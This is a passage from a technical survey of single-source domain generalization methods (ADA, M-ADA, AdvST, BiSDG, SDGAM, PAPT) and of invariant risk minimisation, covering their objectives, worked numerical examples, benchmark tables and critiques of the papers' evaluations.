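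Nobody can search through all distributions, so Volpi and colleagues replace the limit $\rho$ with a price $\gamma$ per unit of distance. A distribution near the source then amounts to a plan for moving the source examples. The loss and the cost are both averages over those examples, so the worst plan moves each one to its own worst point:

$$\sup_P\big\{\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]-\gamma D(P,P_0)\big\}=\mathbb{E}_{(x_0,y_0)\sim P_0}\Big[\sup_x\big\{\ell(w;x,y_0)-\gamma\,c_w(x,x_0)\big\}\Big].$$

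The right-hand side requires only a separate search for each image, which gradient ascent on the pixels can approximate. ADA alternates between perturbing images and training on them.

1. Train the model on the current data, for 100 steps in the digit experiments.
2. Take a sample of images and change each one by gradient ascent, 15 steps for digits, to increase the model's loss minus $\gamma$ times the distance.
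3. Add the changed images to the training set with their original labels, and repeat.

ADA is a special bi-level problem because both levels share one objective. The outer level minimises it over the model's weights and the inner level maximises it over the images, so $G=-F$ in the earlier notation. At an exact inner solution $\nabla_vG=0$, hence $\nabla_vF=0$, and the indirect term of the nested gradient disappears. The model can therefore train on the changed images as if they were ordinary data, without second derivatives. The feature distance also depends on $w$, which adds a term $-\gamma\nabla_wc_w$ to the exact gradient, but Volpi and colleagues leave it out. This shortcut does not work for BiSDG, because its two levels have different objectives.

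*Learning to Learn Single Domain Generalization* (Qiao, Zhao and Peng, 2020) reports that ADA raised average accuracy on Digits from 49.3% to 54.6%, with 10,000 MNIST images for training. Accuracy rose by 7.7 points on both street numbers (SVHN) and digits with coloured backgrounds (MNIST-M), but by only 0.3 points on postcodes (USPS). In their own experiments, Volpi and colleagues found that accuracy on USPS fell. They attribute the drop to the similarity between USPS and MNIST, since training for the worst case does not favour targets close to the source.

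The penalty weight $\gamma$ is hard to choose without target data, but the choice is less critical because every value tested beat ordinary training on the other three targets. Training seven models with weights from 1 down to one millionth, then using the most confident model for each test image, improved accuracy further. On computer-generated street scenes, where the model labelled every pixel, ADA usually did better than ordinary training in new places and weather. The gain was consistent for models trained at night, because the ordinary versions depended heavily on dark scenery.

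### Why adversarial domains stay close to the source

A one-dimensional example illustrates how the price limits the new domains. Suppose one feature $z$ separates dogs from horses, positive values mean dog, and the loss for a dog is $\log(1+e^{-z})$. A photograph of a dog has $z=2$, so the model gives the right class a probability of 88%. The worst point depends strongly on $\gamma$:

- With $\gamma=1$, the feature moves only to 1.87, and the model is still 87% sure of a dog.
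- With $\gamma=0.25$, it moves to 0, where the model is undecided.
- With $\gamma=0.1$, it moves to about $-8$, where the model is almost certain of a horse. The label is still "dog".

A high penalty on distance from the source produces near-copies of the source, and a low penalty produces examples whose labels may be wrong. The infinite penalty on changing a label does not prevent this, because it only fixes the recorded label without checking what the image shows.

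ADA is also limited in how far and in which directions it moves the features. For a large $\gamma$, the feature moves by roughly $\frac1\gamma\nabla_z\ell=\frac1\gamma W^{\top}(p-y)$, where $W$, $p$ and $y$ are again the last layer, the predicted probabilities and the true label. The move is therefore tiny for images that the model already classifies confidently, and it stays within the few directions that the classifier uses. A new background colour that leaves the features unchanged adds no penalty under ADA's distance, but it does not raise the loss either, so gradient ascent does not push the image towards it.

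Qiao and colleagues addressed the problem with M-ADA, which adds a reward for leaving the source domain in pixel space. They first train an auto-encoder on the source images. An auto-encoder is a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. Theirs is a Wasserstein auto-encoder, which also keeps the distribution of the codes close to a fixed one. It reconstructs images like its training data well and unfamiliar ones badly, so its error can serve as a measure of novelty. If $V(x)$ is the reconstruction, each new image comes from gradient ascent on

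$$\ell(w;x,y_0)-\gamma\,c_w(x,x_0)+\beta\,\|x-V(x)\|^2 .$$

The second term keeps the features near the original and the third moves the pixels away from the source. Adding the reconstruction term raised the Wasserstein distance between the source and the new domains from 0.032 to 0.078. After generating each new domain, Qiao and colleagues retrain the auto-encoder on it, so that the next one has to differ from both the source and the earlier new ones.

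### A virtual step on artificial domains

ADA simply adds its images to the training set. M-ADA uses them as held-out domains in a meta-learning step, following the pattern of MLDG. With $L_S$ for the loss on the source and $L_k$ for the loss on the $k$th artificial domain, the objective is

$$L_S(w)+\sum_{k=1}^{K}L_k\big(w-\alpha\nabla L_S(w)\big).$$

MLDG randomly assigns its source domains to the training and held-out parts. Here the real source is always the training part, with the artificial domains held out. The update still includes the gradient of every $L_k$, so the model also trains on the artificial images, with their losses evaluated at model weights shifted by one step.

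Qiao and colleagues tested M-ADA on Digits and on CIFAR-10-C, a collection of small photographs in ten classes with 19 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog. For CIFAR-10-C, they trained the models on clean photographs, and the accuracies below are for the most severe level of corruption.

| Training | Digits | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|
| Source images only | 49.29% | 56.15% |
| ADA | 54.62% | 58.26% |
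| M-ADA without the auto-encoder | 55.43% | 61.92% |
| M-ADA without meta-learning | 58.55% | 64.22% |
| M-ADA | 59.49% | 65.59% |

The version without meta-learning presumably trains on the same artificial domains directly, which would make it the pooled baseline needed for a fair test of nesting. On Digits, the virtual step added 0.9 points and the auto-encoder 4.1. Most of the 0.9 came from USPS, where accuracy rose from 76.1% to 78.5%, while MNIST-M and the synthetic digits (SYN) gained at most 0.2 each. On CIFAR-10-C, the virtual step added 1.4 points, about the same as the standard deviation of 1.2 that Qiao and colleagues report for the full method. The gain was larger for some corruptions, such as impulse noise, where accuracy rose from 40.0% to 45.2%. This is modest evidence for nesting, with gains similar in size to those in the earlier MASF ablation, which used several real sources.

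M-ADA also has the advantage of needing only one model. The ADA ensemble it was compared with had 31.9 million parameters, took 22 milliseconds per prediction and reached 55.8% on Digits. M-ADA had 4.5 million parameters and took 3 milliseconds. On the street scenes, where the score measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, models trained on a motorway at dawn averaged 18.7 with ordinary training, 19.7 with ADA and 22.3 with M-ADA. With fog as the source, M-ADA led ADA by only 0.5 points.

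Accuracy was highest with three artificial domains and fell with more. Peng, Qiao and Zhao (2021), in *Out-of-Domain Generalization from a Single Source*, suggest that later domains move so far from the source that the images may no longer fit their labels. Their implementation relies on small enough steps never changing the true class.

The same paper replaces the auto-encoder with a small network that learns how much random noise to add to the features at each layer and also mixes and softens the labels. This version reached 61.3% on Digits with a quarter fewer parameters, and training took 16 minutes instead of 24. The improvement came almost entirely from SYN, where accuracy rose by 8.2 points, while accuracy on MNIST-M and USPS fell slightly.

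A small amount of labelled target data improved accuracy more than any of these refinements. In a separate experiment, Qiao and colleagues trained M-ADA on MNIST and tested it on SVHN. Accuracy rose from 36.6% without target images to 56.3% after fine-tuning on seven labelled SVHN images per digit, 70 in all.

### Ordinary transformations as domains

The largest improvement on Digits came from changing the kind of image generated, not the optimisation. *AdvST* (Zheng, Huai and Zhang, 2023) kept ADA's objective but restricted the search to standard image transformations. Each new image is made by a random sequence of up to three operations, chosen from 12 that include rotation and translation. Gradient ascent adjusts the settings of these operations, such as the angle of a rotation, instead of every pixel.

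In AdvST's ablation on Digits, a variant of ADA that also rewards uncertain predictions reached 59.3% accuracy. Replacing free pixel changes with transformations raised accuracy to 77.0%. Adding two losses, one that groups images of the same class and one based on the uncertainty of predictions, raised it to 80.0%. On PACS, with photographs as the only source, ADA reached 30.1% accuracy on sketches and AdvST reached 67.7%.

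A likely reason is that a single operation can change an image greatly without changing its class. MNIST digits are white on black, and many house numbers are dark on light. Inverting the colours turns one into the other in one step, whereas gradient ascent on pixels would have to get there in small steps, most of which do not raise the loss. The choice of transformations also draws on human knowledge of which changes are harmless. That knowledge can be wrong, since a 6 turned upside down becomes a 9, but it protects the class much better than an infinite penalty for changing the recorded label.

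AdvST is a strong baseline for nested methods. It solves a min-max problem, so the indirect term of the outer gradient vanishes at the inner solution, and it trains the model directly on the transformed images.

### The two levels of BiSDG

BiSDG, which Heidari and colleagues presented in the Findings of CVPR 2026, a computer vision conference, uses fixed transformations and puts the learning elsewhere. It makes five surrogate domains, each by applying three operations to every source image:

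- colour shifts, with changes of hue and contrast and a partial inversion of bright areas
- geometric distortion, with rotation, translation and shear
- degraded photographs, with inversion, fewer brightness levels and histogram equalisation, which spreads the brightness values evenly
- altered texture, with sharpening, masked patches and changes of contrast
- altered scale and shape, with scaling, rotation and masked patches

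Heidari and colleagues argue that training on such data is a lottery, in which a model does well on targets that happen to resemble the augmented images and badly on others. They therefore want the model to recognise the kind of domain it is in and adjust its features. A small network, the prompt encoder, does this. Its "prompt" is not text but a pair of vectors, a scale $s$ and a shift $b$, which it computes from the features of a whole batch of images. The order of the images makes no difference. Each image's features $z_i$ then become

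$$\tilde z_i=s\odot\frac{z_i-\mu}{\sigma}+b,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each feature over the batch, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. If blurring lowers an edge-sensitive feature in every image of a batch, the standardisation removes the common drop, and the scale and shift can restore a suitable range. The classifier receives both the original features and the adjusted ones.

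In the notation of the first section, the inner variables $v$ are the weights of the feature network and classifier, and the outer variables $w$ are the weights of the prompt encoder. The inner problem uses only the original source images:

$$G(w,v)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell\big(h(x_i),y_i\big)+\lambda\max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}\mathrm{KL}\big(h(x_i),\,h(x_i+\epsilon)\big)\Big].$$

Here $h(x)$ stands for the predicted probabilities, which depend on both $v$ and $w$, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The second term penalises the largest change in the prediction that a small change to the image can cause. Like ADA, it involves a search for a worst case, but it requires only that the prediction stay the same, and the changed images do not accumulate in the training set. In the experiments, $\lambda=0.5$ and $\rho=1$.

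The outer loss $F(w,v)$ is the average classification loss on the five surrogate versions of the same batch. Its gradient updates only the prompt encoder. The feature network and classifier never train directly on surrogate images, so the surrogates influence them only through the prompts. This separation is the most distinctive part of BiSDG, because M-ADA and AdvST both train the whole model on their artificial images.

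### The finite-difference gradient

Heidari and colleagues approximate the inner solution with one gradient step, $v'=v-\alpha\nabla_vG(w,v)$. If $\delta=\nabla_vF(w,v')$ is the outer gradient with respect to the model's weights, the one-step formula gives

$$\frac{dF}{dw}=\nabla_wF(w,v')-\alpha\big[\nabla^2_{vw}G(w,v)\big]^{\top}\delta .$$

The second, indirect term contains a matrix with a row for every model weight and a column for every encoder weight, which is far too large to compute. But the formula uses only the product of this matrix with $\delta$, and this product is a directional derivative.

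Let $q(v)=\nabla_wG(w,v)$, a vector with one entry for each weight of the encoder. For a small number $\varepsilon$, a Taylor expansion gives

$$q(v\pm\varepsilon\delta)=q(v)\pm\varepsilon\big[\nabla^2_{vw}G\big]^{\top}\delta+\varepsilon^2r+O(\varepsilon^3),$$

with the same vector $r$ for both signs. Subtracting the two versions removes $q(v)$ and $\varepsilon^2r$, and dividing by $2\varepsilon$ leaves the required product with an error of order $\varepsilon^2$. The nested gradient becomes

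$$\frac{dF}{dw}\approx\nabla_wF(w,v')-\frac{\alpha}{2\varepsilon}\Big[\nabla_wG(w,v+\varepsilon\delta)-\nabla_wG(w,v-\varepsilon\delta)\Big].$$

Computing the indirect term now takes two additional ordinary gradients of the inner loss. The paper's proof divides by the vector $\delta$, which is not a defined operation, but it reaches the same correct formula.

A small example confirms it. Let the inner loss be $(v-2w)^2/2$ and the outer loss $3v^2/2$, with $v=w=1$, $\alpha=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$.

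- The inner step leads to $v'=1.1$, where the outer gradient is $\delta=3.3$.
- The two perturbed weights are 1.033 and 0.967.
- The gradient of the inner loss with respect to $w$ is $-2(v-2w)$, which is 1.934 at the first point and 2.066 at the second.
- The indirect term is $-\frac{0.1}{0.02}(1.934-2.066)=0.66$.

The exact value is also 0.66, because $v'$ changes by 0.2 for each unit of $w$, and $0.2\times3.3=0.66$. The direct term is zero here because the outer loss does not contain $w$. Since the value is positive, gradient descent lowers $w$, which moves the inner minimum, $2w$, towards the outer minimum at 0.

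In each iteration, BiSDG takes the virtual step, updates the encoder with the approximate gradient, and then takes a real step on the model with the new encoder. The indirect term, unlike the direct term, is multiplied by the model's learning rate $\alpha$, which starts at 0.0001 on Digits and 0.001 on PACS. Unless the matrix product is very large, the indirect term may be too small to matter, and BiSDG would then be close to simply alternating between training the model on the source and training the encoder on the surrogates. Heidari and colleagues do not report the relative size of the two terms.

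### BiSDG compared with AdvST

For Digits, Heidari and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on 10,000 MNIST images. For PACS and DomainNet, they trained a ResNet-18, pretrained on ImageNet, on photographs alone. AdvST used the same networks and sources. Both papers report the mean and standard deviation over five random seeds.

| Benchmark | Target | AdvST | BiSDG | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
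| Digits | SVHN | 67.5 ± 0.7 | 70.1 ± 0.6 | 2.6 |
| | MNIST-M | 79.8 ± 0.7 | 85.2 ± 0.3 | 5.4 |
| | SYN | 78.1 ± 0.9 | 79.8 ± 0.5 | 1.7 |
| | USPS | 94.8 ± 0.4 | 96.0 ± 0.2 | 1.2 |
| | Average | 80.1 | 82.7 | 2.6 |
| PACS | Art paintings | 69.2 ± 1.4 | 70.5 ± 1.4 | 1.3 |
| | Cartoons | 55.3 ± 2.0 | 55.9 ± 1.7 | 0.6 |
| | Sketches | 67.7 ± 1.5 | 69.5 ± 1.9 | 1.8 |
| | Average | 64.1 | 65.3 | 1.2 |
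| DomainNet | Paintings | 42.3 ± 0.1 | 43.1 ± 0.3 | 0.8 |
| | Infographics | 14.8 ± 0.2 | 15.9 ± 0.3 | 1.1 |
| | Clip art | 41.5 ± 0.4 | 43.5 ± 0.4 | 2.0 |
| | Sketches | 30.8 ± 0.3 | 31.9 ± 0.4 | 1.1 |
| | Quick drawings | 5.9 ± 0.2 | 7.1 ± 0.2 | 1.2 |
| | Average | 27.1 | 28.3 | 1.2 |

The gains on Digits and DomainNet are too large to attribute to the choice of seeds. The gains on PACS, which range from 0.6 to 1.8 points, could be due to seeds, because the standard error of each difference is about one point with five seeds per method. Seeds are also only one source of variation. The figures for AdvST match those in its own paper, so the two methods probably ran in different code with different amounts of tuning.

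Half of the total gain on Digits comes from MNIST-M. BiSDG's fixed surrogates include colour shifts and inversion, which may suit MNIST-M's coloured backgrounds particularly well. In the comparison by Zheng and colleagues, an older method, L2D, reached 87.3% on MNIST-M but averaged only 74.5% over the four targets. Heidari and colleagues describe BiSDG as best on all four Digits targets, but they leave L2D out of that comparison, although they include it in the one for PACS.

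### What the ablations leave open

Heidari and colleagues tested two simpler versions of BiSDG on Digits. Omitting the standardisation of features lowered average accuracy from 82.7% to 81.2%. Omitting the adversarial term from the inner loss lowered it to 79.2%, below AdvST. BiSDG's lead on this benchmark therefore depends on a term that is separate from the surrogates and the nested gradient, and that one could also add to ordinary training.

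No ablation compares nested with joint training. The paper justifies the nesting by arguing that joint optimisation often ends in a trivial solution, where the encoder contributes nothing and the method reduces to plain data augmentation. That may be true, but no experiment in the paper supports it. Plain data augmentation is also a strong competitor here, as AdvST showed. The most informative comparison would train an ordinary network on the source and the five surrogates together, with the adversarial term and the same tuning. A second could keep the prompt encoder and train everything on the sum of the two losses. A third could keep the two levels and drop only the indirect term, which would measure the value of the finite-difference gradient.

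The choice of settings is another weakness. Heidari and colleagues varied the number of surrogates, the operations per surrogate, the weight $\lambda$ and the finite-difference size $\varepsilon$, and measured accuracy on SYN, one of the four test domains. Accuracy on SYN was highest with five surrogates, three operations per surrogate, $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the same settings used in the main experiments. If they chose the settings this way, SYN was not an unseen domain, and the results on the other three targets may have benefited too, since all four contain digits. Accuracy was fairly stable as the numbers of surrogates and operations changed, but fell faster when $\lambda$ or $\varepsilon$ rose above its best value.

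Tuning on source images is unreliable because accuracy on more MNIST digits is a poor guide to accuracy on house numbers. *Crafting Distribution Shifts for Validation and Training in Single Source Domain Generalization* (2024) calls validation on the test distribution malpractice and proposes validating on source images under many transformations instead. It uses different transformations for training and validation to keep the validation set independent. Accuracy on such sets correlated closely with accuracy on the real targets. Choosing between methods this way gave a relative improvement of 15.4% over ordinary validation, but for choosing learning rates the improvement was only 1.6%. BiSDG could easily use this idea by leaving one of its five surrogates out of training and choosing the settings on it.

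### The batch behind the prompt

The prompt encoder computes its scale and shift from a batch, and the standardisation uses the mean and spread of the same batch. During training, the batch comes from the source or from one surrogate. Heidari and colleagues do not specify where the batch comes from when the model classifies a target image, although its origin affects how to interpret their results.

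The most natural reading is that the batch consists of unlabelled target images. The prompt could then describe the target domain, as the argument about recognising domains requires. But the model would be adapting to target data at test time, which AdvST does not do, and that extra information could explain part of the gain. Accuracy might also depend on the batch. A doctor with a single scan from a new hospital has no batch, and a batch that mixes scans from several hospitals, or contains mostly one disease, would give misleading averages.

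A batch of one image does not solve the problem, because its mean equals the image's own features. Then $z_i-\mu=0$, and the adjusted features reduce to the shift $b$, whatever the scale. Another option is to store a prompt and the batch statistics from the source domain and use them for every target. This would satisfy the strict definition of domain generalisation, but the prompt could no longer adapt to the target. Reporting accuracy for several batch sizes and for a stored prompt would settle the question.

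### Stored features and image generators

An earlier method from the same group works on one image at a time instead of a batch and has no nested gradient. Yan, Heidari and Guo (2025), in *Single Domain Generalization with Adversarial Memory*, proposed SDGAM, which stores features from training images and regularly replaces many of them with adversarial versions made by noisy gradient ascent on the loss. For each image, the network averages the stored features, weighting similar ones more heavily, and appends the result to the image's own features. Because this average always lies in the space spanned by the stored features, source and target images should look more alike to the classifier.

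SDGAM reached 80.5% on Digits, 59.9% on PACS and 28.7% on DomainNet. Its DomainNet result is slightly higher than BiSDG's 28.3%, mainly because it scored 34.5% on sketches, compared with BiSDG's 31.9%. SDGAM's three authors also worked on BiSDG, yet the BiSDG paper leaves SDGAM out of its comparisons and describes its own DomainNet result as the best. The SDGAM paper leaves out AdvST, which had already reached 64.1% on PACS. In SDGAM's ablation on Digits, accuracy was 77.7% without the adversarial features and 51.7% without the loss that trains the memory, so a memory of ordinary MNIST features alone accounted for most of the gain.

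The newest approach takes its domains from outside the source data. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization*, generate labelled training images with a pretrained text-to-image model. Their method, PAPT, first learns a vector for each class from the source images and puts it in place of the class name in "a photo of a …". It then learns style vectors one at a time, favouring images that differ from all earlier styles but still match the class. Unlike ADA, PAPT does not use the classifier's errors to decide which images to make, and it has no nested optimisation problem for the classifier.

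With each of the four PACS domains used in turn as the single source, average accuracy rose from 46.6% with source images alone to 58.8% with images generated from a plain text description. It rose to 66.3% with learned class vectors and a few named styles, 70.2% with one learned style, and 72.7% with several. On VLCS, where the domains differ mainly in background and viewpoint, PAPT reached 73.4%, nearly ten points above the best earlier method in the comparison. Changing colour and texture does little to address such differences, whereas a generator can produce new scenes.

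BiSDG's 65.3% on PACS uses photographs as the only source, so it is not comparable with the average of 72.7%. For that source, Xu and colleagues report 62.1%, below both BiSDG and AdvST. The table below uses photographs as the source for PACS and DomainNet. A dash means the papers discussed here give no result.

| Method | Origin of the new domains | Virtual step on the model | Digits | PACS | DomainNet |
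|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source images only | None | No | 49.3% | 33.7% | – |
| ADA | Adversarial pixels | No | 54.6% | 37.8% | 24.3% |
| M-ADA | Adversarial pixels and an auto-encoder | Yes | 59.5% | – | – |
| AdvST | Adversarial transformations | No | 80.1% | 64.1% | 27.1% |
| SDGAM | Adversarial features in a memory | No | 80.5% | 59.9% | 28.7% |
| BiSDG | Fixed transformations | Yes | 82.7% | 65.3% | 28.3% |
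| PAPT | Text-to-image model | No | – | 62.1% | – |

PAPT's advantage comes largely from the test with sketches as the source, where it reached 80.3% accuracy on the other three domains. Without generated images, the network reached 27.5%, and images from the plain description "a photo of a [class]" alone raised this to 66.9%. But photographs are one of the three targets in that test, and the generator supplies labelled photographs. The starting styles Xu and colleagues chose for their main experiment (watercolour, oil painting and pixelated images) also overlap with the art paintings in PACS. The classifier has therefore trained on close imitations of at least two target domains, though not on any image from the target datasets.

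## Invariant risk minimisation as a nested problem, 2019 to 2026

The earlier methods simulate a change of domain by holding out a source domain or making artificial ones. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) instead uses the differences between the source domains directly. In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed looking for features on which the same classifier is the best possible in every source domain. These features should leave out cues whose relation to the label varies between domains, such as the green pasture in most photographs of cows.

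Invariant risk minimisation is a bi-level problem, but most researchers replace it with a single-level penalty. Later work found that features can have a low penalty even when they violate the nested problem's constraint, and that the nested problem itself can fail when there are few source domains.

### One classifier for every domain

Let $\Phi$ be the representation, $v$ the classifier that acts on its output, and $R_e$ the average loss in domain $e$. The IRM problem is

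$$\min_{\Phi,\,v}\;\sum_e R_e(v\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad v\in\arg\min_{\bar v}R_e(\bar v\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every source domain } e.$$

The representation is the outer variable and the classifier $v$ is the inner one. Each source domain has its own inner problem, and the same $v$ has to solve all of them. Most representations have no such $v$, so the constraint rules them out.

For squared error and the usual classification loss, the best unrestricted classifier predicts the average label for given features. The constraint therefore requires

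$$\mathbb{E}_e[Y\mid\Phi(X)=z]=\mathbb{E}_{e'}[Y\mid\Phi(X)=z]$$

for any two source domains and every feature value $z$ that occurs in both. This excludes conditional shift in the features, at least in the average label, but allows covariate shift. Methods that make the features equally distributed in all domains have a different aim, and they can discard a useful feature just because it is more common in one domain.

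Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the idea with a regression. A variable $X_1$ has variance $\sigma^2$, the label $Y$ is $X_1$ plus noise of the same variance, and $X_2$ is $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. One source domain has $\sigma^2=10$ and the other $\sigma^2=20$. Predicting $Y$ from $X_1$ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both domains. Predicting it from $X_2$ alone gives 0.952 in the first and 0.976 in the second. With both variables, the best coefficients are 0.09 and 0.91 in the first domain and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. A model trained on the pooled data therefore relies almost entirely on $X_2$, and predicts very badly in any domain where something other than $Y$ changes $X_2$. IRM keeps only $X_1$, which is also the cause of $Y$.

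### The coloured digits

The best-known test of IRM is Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits coloured red or green. Digits 0 to 4 are labelled 0 and digits 5 to 9 are labelled 1, and then a random quarter of the labels are flipped. Each final label has a matching colour, but the colour is switched in 20% of images in one source domain, 10% in the other and 90% in the target.

Among red images, the share with label 1 is therefore 80% in the first source, 90% in the second and only 10% in the target. Among images of the digits 5 to 9, the share is 75% in all three. Using both cues does not satisfy the constraint either, because the share among red images of the digits 5 to 9 is 92% in the first source and 96% in the second. Apart from a representation that contains no information, only shape gives the same label probabilities in both sources.

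Arjovsky and colleagues trained small networks on this problem. Pooled training reached 87.4% accuracy on the sources and 17.1% on the target. IRM, in the relaxed form described below, reached 70.8% on the sources and 66.9% on the target. Pooled training on grey images, which lack the colour cue, reached 73.0% on the target. The best possible accuracy from shape alone is 75%.

Arjovsky and colleagues' comparison of IRM with pooled training gave IRM an advantage. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that IRM's settings were chosen partly by accuracy on the target domain, while those for pooled training were chosen arbitrarily. They repeated the experiment with squared error and 100 random settings for each method. IRM still had a clearly lower target loss overall, but choosing the settings on the source domains would have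 selected a model worse than one that always predicts zero.

### From two levels to one

Solving the nested problem exactly would require fitting a classifier in every domain for each candidate representation, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the constraints with a penalty on how far the classifier $v$ is from optimal in each domain.

The first candidate for the penalty was the distance between $v$ and the domain's own best classifier, but it behaves badly near the solution. In the regression example, suppose the representation is $(X_1, cX_2)$. When $c$ is small, the best classifier compensates with a large coefficient on the second feature, about $0.91/c$ when $\sigma^2=10$. At $c=0.01$ the coefficient is 91, but at $c=0$ the second feature is useless and the coefficient can be zero. The penalty is therefore discontinuous at the representation that the method should find.

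The squared gradient $\|\nabla_vR_e(v\circ\Phi)\|^2$ avoids this problem. For a linear classifier and a convex loss, it is zero exactly when $v$ is optimal, and it changes smoothly with $c$. But it can also be made small by a trick. Halving all the features and doubling $v$ leaves every prediction unchanged and, for squared error, divides the penalty by four. To prevent this, Arjovsky and colleagues fix the classifier. They show that for linear predictors a single number, 1, is enough, so $\Phi$ now outputs the prediction itself. The result is called IRMv1:

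$$\min_\Phi\;\sum_e\left[R_e(\Phi)+\lambda\left(\frac{d}{ds}R_e(s\,\Phi)\Big|_{s=1}\right)^{\!2}\right].$$

With $\lambda=0$, IRMv1 is pooled training. Like MLDG, it differentiates a gradient, but only the gradient with respect to the single number $s$, and it leaves no inner problem to solve.

The price is a much weaker test of invariance. For squared error and $\lambda\to\infty$, the relaxed constraint is

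$$\mathbb{E}_e\big[\Phi(X)\,(\Phi(X)-Y)\big]=0,$$

which is one equation per domain. It only requires that multiplying all predictions by a common factor cannot reduce the loss. The original constraint requires the predictions to be right on average at every value of $\Phi(X)$ separately. A model can be overconfident at some values and underconfident at others and still satisfy the relaxed version. Arjovsky and colleagues saw this possibility and left open whether it mattered.

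### Predictors that pass the relaxed test

Kamath and colleagues showed that it can matter in a version of the coloured digits with just two binary inputs, shape and colour. Shape now disagrees with the label in 10% of cases, and colour in 20% in one source and 25% in the other. Let the labels be $-1$ and $1$. Let $a$ be the prediction when both cues point to 1, and $b$ the prediction when shape points to 1 and colour to $-1$. Opposite inputs get opposite predictions. If colour disagrees with the label at rate $\beta$, the relaxed constraint becomes

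$$(0.9-0.8\beta)\,a^2+(0.1+0.8\beta)\,b^2=(0.9-\beta)\,a+(\beta-0.1)\,b .$$

This condition is linear in $\beta$, so a pair $(a,b)$ that satisfies it in two domains satisfies it in all of them, and adding source domains of the same kind rules out no further solutions. There are four solutions. One always predicts zero, and another ($a=b=0.8$) uses only shape. The other two ($a=0.956$, $b=0.294$ and the same values swapped) both depend on colour.

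IRMv1 with a very large $\lambda$ selects the solution with the lowest source loss of the four, $a=0.956$, $b=0.294$. The losses below are half the mean squared error. In the target, colour disagrees with the label in 90% of cases.

| Predictor | First source | Second source | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Nested IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Relaxed IRM | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
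| Always zero | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The relaxed solution does worse on the target than pooled training because it depends even more on colour. In this example, the relaxation harms only the confidence of the predictions. All three trained predictors give the label indicated by shape when the two cues conflict, so they assign the same labels and have the same accuracy.

Solving the equation for a general noise level shows that the two extra solutions exist only when shape disagrees with the label in less than about 14.6% of cases. The original benchmark has 25% noise, so the relaxed and nested problems agree there. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on images with the lower noise level, IRMv1 and pooled training had about the same target loss. IRMv1 was more clearly worse than pooled training when the network processed shape and colour separately.

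Nested IRM can also select an invariant predictor that fails in the target domain, because an invariant relation between features and labels does not guarantee an invariant loss. In another example by Kamath and colleagues, two inputs each have a stable relation to the label, but no predictor that combines them is invariant. The second input is zero, and so uninformative, with probability $1/3 + 2\theta$, where $\theta$ varies by domain. If $\theta$ is negative in all the sources, the second input is informative more often there and IRM selects it. In a target where $\theta$ is close to $1/3$, the second input is almost always zero and the predictor is useless, while the first input would have worked as well as it did in the sources.

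Sampling noise adds a further difficulty in real data, because it makes every correlation differ slightly between source domains. In one test, Kamath and colleagues changed the correlations in three source domains by at most half a percentage point, and the only predictor they found that satisfied the relaxed constraint always predicted zero. A moderate $\lambda$ avoids this, but there is no principled way to choose one without target data.

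### How many source domains IRM needs

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, asked how many domains the nested problem needs to exclude unstable features. In their model, a label $y=\pm1$ produces two groups of normally distributed features. Given the label, the invariant features have the same distribution in every domain, while the $d_e$ environmental features have a mean $y\mu_e$ and a variance $\sigma_e^2$ that depend on the domain. The learner sees a mixture of all the features and has unlimited data from each of $E$ source domains.

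If the mixture and the representation are linear, there is a sharp threshold at $E=d_e$. When $E>d_e$, every non-trivial solution that satisfies the IRM constraint ignores the environmental features, except in degenerate cases. When $E\le d_e$ and the means are linearly independent, some solution satisfies the constraint, uses environmental features and has a lower loss than the best invariant predictor, so that predictor is not the IRM optimum.

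For example, suppose that the greenness and brightness of the background have means $(2y,y)$ in one training domain and $(y,2y)$ in another, each with variance 1. Neither feature has a stable relation to the label, but their sum has mean $3y$ and variance 2 in both domains, so its best coefficient is 3 in both. The sum therefore passes the invariance test, but in a domain with means $(-2y,-y)$ it usually predicts the wrong label. A third training domain with means $(2y,2y)$ would reveal the instability, because the best coefficient there is 4.

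Colored MNIST has two sources and one unstable cue, so it meets the threshold, although its features are not normally distributed. PACS has three sources at a time, but photographs differ from sketches in far more than two ways, so it falls short. Arjovsky and colleagues had also proved that linear IRM works with enough domains, but under a stricter condition, which requires at least $d-r+d/r$ domains for a representation of rank $r$ in $d$ dimensions. With 10 invariant and 100 environmental features, this means 111 domains at the ideal rank of 10, compared with 101 in the analysis by Rosenfeld and colleagues.

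Their non-linear result concerns the penalised objective. They construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features close to the source data and all the features elsewhere. On the sources, it almost always agrees with the best invariant predictor, and its penalty shrinks exponentially as $d_e$ grows. On nearly all target examples, it behaves like a predictor trained on the pooled sources, provided the target's mean is clearly farther from each source mean, and from that mean's mirror image, than a typical source example is from its own mean. If the correlations are also strongly reversed, and the sources are similar enough to one another, almost all of its predictions on the target are wrong.

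The theorem shows that such a predictor exists and that its objective value is close to that of a good one, but not that gradient descent would find it. To become such a predictor, a network would have to learn to change its behaviour just where the training data end. Still, a small penalty on the source domains is not evidence of invariance in a distant domain.

In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) construct problems where the data determine the invariant features and an exhaustive search would find them from a moderate number of examples. Under a hardness assumption about a related sparse-recovery problem, no polynomial-time algorithm can do so. They also find that, for shifts caused by the label, the number of examples needed grows with the inverse square of a measure of domain diversity, so halving the diversity quadruples the data required.

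### When the nested solution is optimal

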